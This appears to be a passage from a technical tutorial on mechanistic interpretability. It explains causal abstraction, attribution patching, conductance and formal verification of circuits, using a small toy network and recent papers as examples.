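For each phrase in the tree, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs at each of many candidate places. They then searched for the largest subset of examples in which every swap produced the output the tree predicted. For almost every phrase, this subset was a substantial share of the examples for BERT and much smaller for the BiLSTM. The best place for the relation between the two object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence.

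The comparison between the two networks is good evidence that BERT uses something like the tree. The size of a subset is harder to interpret. Only one swap in it has to change the prediction, so a large subset could consist mostly of swaps that weren't expected to change it. The researchers also picked the best subset and the best place after running the tests.

They repeated the search with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from the activations. The probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every place, but the swaps showed that it affected the output at only a few. The same can happen in the original small network, where h1 − h2 shows whether both inputs are 1 but is not used to compute y.

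### Searching for a direction

The 2021 method swapped the whole set of activations above a word. *Distributed alignment search*, which came later, looks for directions instead. The analyst chooses a layer, a hypothesis and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy, and then trains a rotation of the layer's activations:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates.
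2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training, measure the accuracy on new pairs.

For the small network, a 45° rotation is enough. It turns the axes h1 and h2 into h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, up to scale.

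Hierarchical equality is a standard test for the method. The input is two pairs of objects, and the output is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues report that this algorithm is not visible in the weights of a network trained on the task, but that a learned rotation reveals it.

### Maps that can fit anything

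A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, almost any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of almost any network that performs it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
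- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct outputs.

If no two inputs produce the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved in a swap from their activations and substitute whatever activations produce the predicted output.

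The second assumption is essential, as the small network shows. Suppose an algorithm first computes Q, which is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and then outputs 1 when exactly one of Q and x2 is 1. Its output always equals x1. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, setting Q to its source value of 1 changes the algorithm's output from 0 to 1. But both inputs produce h1 = h2 = 0 in the network, so no swap in the first hidden layer can change its output, however complicated the map. This rules out the algorithm for that layer. Large language models probably lose much less information about their inputs, so the theorem is more likely to apply to them.

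Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations had worked worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest where the analyzed network stores its intermediate results. With the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was still above 80% when the analyzed network was untrained, with random weights.

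The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the hypothesis was that they detect which order the names appear in. The flexible map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models. It also aligned the hypothesized algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. In these cases the map must be supplying the computation that the model lacks.

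One reply is to allow only rotations. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a rotation rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, while a large flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction assumes that networks store features along directions. Researchers have found apparent exceptions, and Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave the choice of map open and decide it by experiment. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task.

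Testing the map on new kinds of cases is a better safeguard. The flexible map worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but it failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one of the hierarchical equality algorithms, even the flexible map stayed at about 50%.

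Simple maps can also make the network easier to repair. Changing two weights is enough to stop h3 from depending on h1 + h2. But if a unit is defined only after a second network transforms the activations, there may be no small set of weights to change.

### Several explanations for one network

Even with simple units, more than one explanation can fit a network's behaviour. The small network contains two circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly when run alone. One is the whole network, and the other leaves out h2. The first supports the explanation that the output is 1 if either h1 or h2 is active, while the second supports the explanation that the output copies h1.

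*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted such alternatives in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 readings, about 536 per circuit. They also took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where interchange interventions would match an algorithm perfectly. They found 159, with some for each algorithm.

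The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons.

These are toy networks, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so we don't know how common the problem is there.

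The paper considers whether it matters if an explanation is unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an explanation that predicts what the network will do and helps people control it may not need to be the only one.

This pragmatic standard is more demanding than it sounds, because explanations that make the same predictions about normal behaviour can make different predictions about repairs. Someone who thinks the small network's output copies h1 would expect cutting h1 to remove the influence of x1, but h2 would still carry it when x2 is 0. The paper also suggests stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for every component and justify each one it leaves out. Such a test would reject the circuit without h2, even though it is the one we would choose if we preferred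 the smallest circuit.

### Scores computed from recorded activations

Intervening on each of thousands of sparse autoencoder features to choose among them is slow, so researchers often rank the features by how closely their activations follow the behaviour of interest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) proves that such scores generally don't determine the effect of intervening on a feature.

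The small network shows why. On every input, h1 + h3 = 1. Suppose an analyst has recorded all the activations and outputs but doesn't know the equation for y. For any number c, the rule

y = 1 − h3 + c(h1 + h3 − 1)

fits the records perfectly, because the bracket is always 0. Now raise h3 by 0.1 and hold h1 fixed. The output changes by 0.1 × (c − 1), which is −0.1 if c is 0, nothing if c is 1 and +0.2 if c is 3. The records allow an effect of any size and either sign. A correlation, a difference between group averages and a probe's coefficient are all calculated from the same records, so none of them can settle the question.

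Guo and colleagues prove this for any intervention whose average change to the activations points partly outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary. They assume the analyst knows nothing else about the later layers that would rule out the rival rules. More data helps only if the new activations vary in new directions. In their experiments, each set of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so the recorded activations varied in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside them. With a much larger data set, less of the intervention might lie outside the recorded directions.

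The remedy is to use the network's own gradients, which give the effect of a small intervention on each recorded prompt. In tests on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, researchers ablated single features and checked whether the probability of the answer rose or fell. Among ablations that had an effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly 91% to 97% of the time, and probes did so 17% to 35% of the time.

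The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes also read only the last word of the prompt, while many of the features were active only on earlier words. Both choices put probes at a disadvantage in the comparison. But the method also affects which features an analyst would choose. In every task and model, sets of features selected by gradients had larger effects on new prompts than those selected by correlation or by probe coefficients.

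One example shows how misleading a ranking can be. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely changed this figure. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. (The researchers picked this example after seeing the results.)

### Matching a claim to its evidence

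Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had made a broader argument in February 2026, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort claims about networks by Pearl's three levels of causal question, which concern association, intervention and counterfactuals, and argue that evidence from one level can't support a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

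| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This intervention affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the intervention will work on new attacks |
| On one prompt, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change works for this run | The change works for other prompts |

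A trained sparse autoencoder provides a compact description of the activations, but there may be others, and the network may not use this one. A label such as "feet" or "honesty" may predict when a feature is active without establishing what the feature does. Joshi and colleagues note that automatically written labels can score well even on random structure. A successful ablation of a circuit establishes the effect of that ablation, but other parts of the network may also contribute to the behaviour.

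For a chosen neuron or direction, an analyst can test a counterfactual claim by rerunning the prompt with its value changed. It is therefore too pessimistic to describe counterfactual claims, the third level, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactual claims about a concept are harder to verify. To find out what the model would have done had it judged a request harmless, the analyst needs to know which activations represent that judgement, and the evidence may fit several answers.

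By this standard, Sun and colleagues' score for the 11th neuron in the third hidden layer of their income network supports a claim about the effect of forcing that neuron to one value on their sampled inputs. It doesn't establish that the neuron represents gender, or that gender can affect the prediction only through that neuron.

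## Estimating the effects of many neurons cheaply

Scoring all 67,226 neurons of Sun and colleagues' clothing classifier on 1,000 images would take about 67 million runs, because each neuron needs a separate altered run on each image. Gradients take far less computation. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope of the output with respect to every neuron. However, a slope describes the effect of a very small change, while ablations and patches usually make large ones.

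### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a way to approximate activation patching with these slopes. Suppose a neuron has activation a on the current input and a + δ on the other input. Let M(a) be the outcome as a function of this one activation, with the later layers recomputed. The exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), and a Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + higher-order terms

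Attribution patching keeps only M′(a)δ, the slope times the change in activation. However many neurons there are, this takes two forward passes to get the activations on both inputs and one backward pass to get the slopes on one of them. For the 1,000 images, that is 3,000 passes instead of 67 million. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used this method to score the connections between components, and it was better at finding circuits than earlier automated methods.

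In the small network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), so the slope of y with respect to h1 or h2 is 1 while h3 is on and 0 while h3 is off. Comparing the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0) gives:

| Patch | Slope | Estimate for h1 and for h2 | Exact effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the run on (1, 0), with values from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Into the run on (0, 0), with values from (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros are correct. Exact patches also give zeros, because h1 and h2 are redundant on this input. A more accurate estimate of the effect of removing one neuron would therefore be no more informative.

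### Where the estimates go wrong

Attribution patching can make a real error when x2 is a fraction. On the input (1, 1/2), h1 is 1, h2 is 1/2, and the sum inside h3 is −1/2. The slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts that removing h1 does nothing. But removing it raises the sum to 1/2 and lowers y from 1 to 1/2. This is *saturation*, where the output is flat around the current activation but not further away.

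The estimate can also overshoot. If the output is ReLU(h − 1) and h falls from 1.1 to 0, the output falls by only 0.1, but the slope at h = 1.1 is 1, so the estimated fall is 1.1.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the next term of the expansion, ½M″(a)δ², to detect and correct such errors. The reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the original estimate. For example, if M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the estimate is 4, the second-order term is also 4, and the exact effect is 8. The reliability score is 1, which indicates that the error may be as large as the estimate.

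The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patched neuron. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Using the curvature of the whole later network instead takes one extra backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

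With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with a poor reliability score. However, the theory assumes smooth functions. With ReLUs the second-order term vanishes, as it did in the Taylor estimate for inputs, so a single correction does not improve the estimate for the input (1, 1/2). Several steps would help, because the later ones measure the slope beyond the kink.

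*AtP* (2024) describes two causes of false zeros in language models. The first is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, so small changes hardly matter but a large change could redirect it. The analyst can correct for this by recomputing the attention exactly and using slopes only for the later layers. The second is cancellation between routes that raise the outcome and routes that lower it, where a small error on either side can hide a real effect. Randomly switching off parts of the backward pass exposes these cases. To check for effects the method still misses, the analyst can patch random groups of low-scoring components and put a statistical limit on the size of those effects.

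Compensation by later layers is only sometimes a problem for slope estimates. A slope includes those layers' response to a tiny change, so it should capture most compensation that grows in proportion to the damage, which is the pattern Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu usually found. It misses compensation that starts only after a large change.

### Integrated gradients for hidden neurons

Integrated gradients is less prone to saturation, because it averages slopes along a path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden neurons. The *conductance* of a neuron h is the part of the inputs' attribution that flows through it:

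conductance of h = Σi (xi − x′i) ∫ (∂y/∂h)(∂h/∂xi) dt

where x′ is the reference input, and t runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own implementation was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that a simpler formula gives the same result. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs is just the rate at which h changes along the path, so

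conductance of h = ∫ (∂y/∂h)(dh/dt) dt

In practice, the analyst divides the path into steps, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in h since the previous step, and adds the products. One forward and one backward pass per step give the slopes for all the neurons.

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), h1 and h2 both equal t. h3 is on until t reaches 1/2, so the slope of y with respect to each of h1 and h2 is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. h1 and h2 therefore each have a conductance of 1/2, which is also their Shapley value when they are the only players. The conductance of h3 is 1, because y rises by as much as h3 falls.

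Conductance is complete for each layer, which means the scores in any one layer sum to the change in the output. Unlike with Shapley values, including h3 in the analysis doesn't reduce the scores of h1 and h2.

Other versions follow a different path or simplify the sum. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe one that treats the hidden layer as the input and moves its activations in a straight line. Conductance instead uses the activations that the network produces on the intermediate inputs. A common shortcut multiplies each neuron's total change by its average slope along the input path, which Arora and colleagues call "technically mathematically incorrect". The methods agree at (1, 0) but not when we compare (1, 1/2) with (0, 1/2), where the total effect is again 1:

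| Method | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Attribution patching, slope at (1, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact patch into the reference run | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Attribution patching, slope at the reference | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Conductance | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Straight line through the activations | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Total change times average slope | 3/4 | 3/8 | 9/8 |

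The shortcut may do little harm in practice. Arora and colleagues report that it agrees closely with conductance on a benchmark of language models.

### Do the scores predict interventions?

Completeness guarantees that the scores predict the effect of resetting a whole layer to its reference values, but it doesn't guarantee this for part of a layer. For example, at (1, 0), h1 and h2 each have a conductance of 1/2, but removing either one alone has no effect.

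Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image, then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the plain slope times the difference in activation. In the second, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Conductance was no more accurate and took about 40 times as long to compute. They still advise against relying on plain slopes in general, because of saturation.

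Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters from an image classifier and correlated the effects with several scores. The correlation was 0.92 for slope times activation, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favours slopes because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope. That is a fair defence of conductance as a way of dividing credit, but on this evidence slope times activation better predicts the effect of removing a single filter, and it takes less compute.

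Conductance identified small groups of filters whose removal changed the network's prediction. On average, removing 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough. In a second test, classifiers that used only five filters were 68.9% accurate when the researchers chose the filters by conductance and 56.9% accurate when they chose them by slope times activation. The second test shows that high-conductance filters carry information about the class, but not that they cause the original network's prediction.

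### Do gradients show only correlation?

Sun and colleagues considered gradients for finding faulty neurons and rejected them because a gradient-based method "draws conclusion based on statistical correlations". Yet they had just described such a method as measuring how much perturbing a neuron affects the output, and that is an intervention. For a single input, the slope with respect to h at its current value a is the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of

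[y under do(h = a + ε) − y] / ε

This calculation doesn't use correlations between neurons. In the small network, h1 equals y on all four binary inputs, so the two are perfectly correlated, but the slope of y with respect to h1 at (1, 0) is 0. Geiger and colleagues likewise accept that attribution methods "certainly measure causal properties", but they object that one can learn little about what a neuron does from a single number.

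The main weakness of a slope is that it measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a repair may need a large one. By forcing neurons to take set values, CARE can detect effects that a slope misses because of saturation, but it can still miss redundant neurons, as slopes do. Only experiments can show whether CARE's scores identify better neurons to repair.

### Contribution decomposition

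Conductance is fast enough to compute for every channel (the output of one convolutional filter) of a large image classifier on tens of thousands of images. In March 2026, Melander and colleagues did this for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. Their outcome was the logit of the network's top-ranked class. They used 10 steps per image and added up the scores at all positions in a channel to get its *contribution*. The calculation took 4.1 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.3 hours for a version based on plain slopes.

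A channel's contribution can show whether it supports or opposes the prediction, which a ReLU's activation can't show because it is never negative. In early layers, the channels that supported the prediction most at some positions in an image also tended to oppose it most at others. This tendency was weaker in later layers. Contributions were also sparser than activations, so many active channels had little influence on the prediction.

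To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the positive contributions instead of the activations. Each feature, or *mode*, is a weighted group of channels. The autoencoders reconstructed contributions about as well as they did activations (an average R² of 0.85 against 0.84), but the contribution modes matched individual classes more closely than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers.

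Some of this closer match follows from the design. Each contribution measures an effect on the logit of the predicted class, so the data contain information about that class even though the autoencoder never receives a label. The ablation results are better evidence. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and had largely no effect on other classes. Across classes, contribution modes led to more selective ablations than activation modes did. The researchers didn't test simply removing the channels with the highest average contribution to the class, so it is unclear how much the grouping into modes helped.

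The results were weaker for a vision transformer, but the difference between contributions and activations was more striking. In its later layers, removing the channels most prominent in a class's activation mode hurt unrelated classes more than the class itself.

### Matryoshka attribution

All these methods calculate a score from a formula. Matryoshka attribution, the ranking method that Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, instead learns its scores by gradient descent:

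1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Choose a pair of inputs and a random number k of components to keep.
3. Convert each score s into a weight between 0 and 1, using σ(s + c). Here σ is an S-shaped function, and the constant c makes the weights sum to k.
4. Run the network on the original input. Set each component to a mixture of its normal value and its value on the other input, with the weight as the normal value's share.
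5. Measure how well the original behaviour survives, and use one backward pass to adjust the scores. Then return to step 2.

Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after one update are approximately a form of integrated gradients, measured relative to the average component. Later updates capture more than this because they measure slopes while other components are partly patched. Only differences between scores matter. At (1, 0) compared with (0, 0), h1 and h2 always receive the same update, so their scores stay tied at 0.

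Matryoshka attribution beat every baseline on the benchmark's public test set, including attribution patching, integrated gradients, three methods that modify the backward pass, two earlier methods that learn which components to keep, and exact patching of one component at a time. The win over exact patching shows that a ranking can be poor even when every individual effect is measured without error. On the official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution's lead over the runner-up ranged from 45.9% to 343.0% across combinations of model and task.

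The leaderboard score divides a circuit's logit difference by the full network's and averages this ratio over circuits of different sizes. Large circuits dominate the average. Circuits that matched the network perfectly at every size would score about 1, so Matryoshka attribution's score of 5.6 means that its circuits strongly exaggerate the behaviour. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that oppose the answer.

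Arora and colleagues recognise these problems and add a second measure, *compactness*, which counts how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their standard method scored higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component. A version trained more on small circuits beat integrated gradients but scored lower on the original measure.

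The method needs little more compute than attribution patching, since each update takes one backward pass and 500 updates were enough to rank attention heads and MLP blocks. It can also rank weights, by mixing a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning instead of mixing activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before fine-tuning undid one behaviour that fine-tuning had taught, with little loss of other abilities.

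## Checking an attribution to hidden neurons

Any method that scores neurons will return a ranking, even when no small group of neurons is responsible for the behaviour. The neurons at the top are therefore only candidates, which the analyst has to test with further interventions. Four things need checking:

- The named neurons are sufficient, so the behaviour survives when only they work normally.
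- They are necessary, so the behaviour disappears without them.
- None of them is superfluous.
- All this holds beyond the particular inputs and replacement values that the analyst tried.

### Sufficient and necessary

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a standard pair of scores for the first two. Let m(C) be the average outcome when only the neurons in C work normally and the rest are fixed at their means. A typical outcome is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Then

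faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

where "rest" means every neuron outside C. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This completeness has nothing to do with the property of the same name in integrated gradients.)

They applied both scores to Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb must be "have", not "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons from the MLP blocks, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both scores. This is good evidence that a claim about individual neurons can pass a demanding test in a fairly large model, though the sentences follow a few simple templates.

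Because both scores are ratios of averages, errors on different prompts can cancel out. A circuit that doubles the logit difference on half of the prompts and reduces it to zero on the other half can have a faithfulness of 1. Comparing the circuit with the network prompt by prompt reveals these errors.

The requirements can also conflict. Take the small network on the input (1, 0), and replace the neurons outside the circuit with their values from (0, 0):

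| Circuit in the first hidden layer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary. The pair is sufficient and necessary, but a sufficient circuit needs only one of the two neurons. No choice is sufficient, necessary and minimal, so the analyst has to decide which requirement matters.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

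If h2 is left out of the circuit by fixing it at 0, the circuit matches the small network on all four binary inputs but not on (1/2, 0). Tests on a few inputs can't rule out such errors on nearby inputs.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) rule them out with a neural network verifier, which proves that a property holds for every input in a region. They call a circuit *input-robust* if, with the neurons outside it held at fixed values, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in the region.

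A verifier normally examines one network, while this property compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. Interval arithmetic is enough to do this for the small network. Let the region be every input within 0.1 of (1, 0) in each coordinate, and let the circuit leave out h2:

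- In the full network, h1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and h2 in [0.8, 1.2]. The sum inside h3 is therefore negative, so y is 1.
- In the circuit, h1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and h2 is 0. This puts h3 in [0, 0.1] and y in [0.9, 1].

The outputs differ by at most 0.1, so the circuit is input-robust here for any tolerance of 0.1 or more.

Second, a circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on a given input stays within the tolerance when the neurons outside it take any values that some input in a region would give them. The circuit without h2 fails this test on the input (0, 0) if the region includes (1, 0), because patching in h2 = 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, a change that zero ablation would not reveal.

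To check patching-robustness, Hadad and colleagues again join two copies, but with separate inputs. The first copy is the full network, which can take any input in the region. The second is the circuit, which runs on the given input and takes the activations of its missing neurons from the first copy. A version with three copies checks both kinds of robustness at once.

### What verification changed

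Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small vision networks. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images. The search started with the whole network and went through its neurons or filters one at a time, from the output backwards, removing each one if the circuit still passed. One version of the search checked only the three images, while the other required a proof for every image in a small region around each of them:

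| Network | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size of verified circuits | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (neurons) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (filters) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (filters) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (filters) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

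The sampled circuits took about 0.3 seconds or less to find. All the verified circuits held over the region by design, because the search kept only removals that the verifier had proved safe. This guarantee required few extra components. On MNIST, the verified circuits included an average of 4.1 neurons that the sampled circuits lacked, and omitted an average of 0.8 neurons that the sampled circuits included.

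The 19.2% figure depends heavily on the settings, which allow each pixel to change by up to 0.01 and the logit of the correct class to differ by up to 2. With half that pixel change, 46% of the sampled circuits held, and with five times as much, none did. When the circuit only had to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% held. The comparison also puts sampling at a disadvantage because it used only three images. Testing random or deliberately difficult images from the region would probably have caught some of the failures.

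Hadad and colleagues built MNIST circuits with a tighter tolerance of 0.5 to test a range of patched values. Of the circuits found with zero patching, 58.0% stayed within this tolerance over the whole range, as did 55.7% of those found with mean patching. All of the verified circuits did, and they were slightly smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero patching and 19.2 for mean patching.

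The stronger guarantee probably needed fewer neurons because the replacement values came from images very close to the original, so the neurons outside the circuit kept almost their normal activations. In the small network, patching from inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0) keeps h1 at 0.9 or more and h2 at 0.8 or more, so the output on (1, 0) stays at 1 even if the circuit contains neither neuron. In a related experiment, one search removed every component of the network for a similar reason. Patching-robustness over a narrow range therefore doesn't show that the neurons left out of the circuit are unimportant. To show that, the range has to include inputs on which the network behaves differently.

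Verification is also limited to small networks. The MNIST network has two hidden layers, with 13 and 11 neurons, and the largest of the four networks has 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

For larger models, researchers can search for counterexamples instead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites earlier work that found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model. One such input refutes a claim that the circuit always matches the network, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim.

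### Four grades of minimality

A claim that a circuit is minimal can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a toy network whose output is the XOR of six components. (The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.) The components are

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also returns x2 on every input:

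| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, since it needs v1 but not v6. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of this grade, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.) Removing any one component from the circuit of v1, v2 and v3 breaks it, yet v2 and v3 can be removed together because they cancel. The circuit of v2 and v4 has no useless part, but v1 alone does the same job.

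Higher grades of minimality take more checks to establish. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Passing through the components repeatedly until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but this can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the size. Neither method guarantees subset-minimality, because neither tests removing every group of components.

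### Why monotonicity matters

A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that under a monotonic test, a search that tries each component once, and removes it if the remaining circuit still passes, gives a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller circuit that passes. Suppose the final circuit did contain a smaller one that passes. When the search tried one of the extra components, the remaining circuit would have included the smaller one and therefore passed, so the search would have removed that component.

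The XOR network breaks this rule because v1 passes alone but v1 and v2 together fail. Ordinary networks can break it too. If a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x from three neurons, removing any one of them changes the output for positive x, but removing the first two together does not. Components that oppose one another are common in language models, so testing removals one at a time can leave unnecessary components in a circuit.

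Hadad and colleagues give conditions that guarantee monotonicity. The circuit must pass both robustness tests together, the region that supplies patched values must contain the input region, and any activations that can occur separately must also be able to occur together. The small network violates the last condition, because h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 never occur together, and neurons in successive layers will usually violate it too. The theorem is therefore hard to apply to a real network, although a test can be monotonic without meeting these conditions.

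Monotonicity also links sufficient circuits to necessary ones. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Any sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest group that does so is a smallest circuit. Likewise, the smallest group with a member in every sufficient circuit is a smallest blocking set. For the small network on (1, 0), with replacement values from (0, 0), the only blocking set in the first hidden layer is h1 and h2 together, so h1 alone or h2 alone is a smallest circuit.

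Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to judge how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size. They list the blocking sets of up to three components, then compute the smallest group of components that includes at least one from each set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this group, and if the group is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. In tests on 50 MNIST images, some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched this lower bound. Even with blocking sets limited to three components, each image required thousands of calls to the verifier.

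### Statistical guarantees for larger models

Asiaee offers a weaker guarantee that doesn't require a verifier. *Certified interventional fidelity* estimates the average result of an intervention test and puts an interval around it. The analyst

1. states how inputs and interventions will be drawn, and chooses a score between 0 and 1;
2. draws an input and an intervention, runs the network, and records the score;
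3. updates the interval for the true average;
4. stops when the whole interval is above the required value, or when the budget runs out.

Step 4 would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval, so Asiaee uses a *confidence sequence*, which has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once. A simple version has a half-width of

√(ln(2/δn) / 2n), where δn = 6δ/(π²n²)

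after n samples. The permitted error probabilities δn add up to δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Being able to stop at any time has a price. After the 738 samples that would give a margin of 0.05 if fixed in advance, the simple sequence gives 0.109.

A second version usually gives a much narrower range. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The analyst therefore rejects any value for which the gambler reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, this happens quickly for wrong values.

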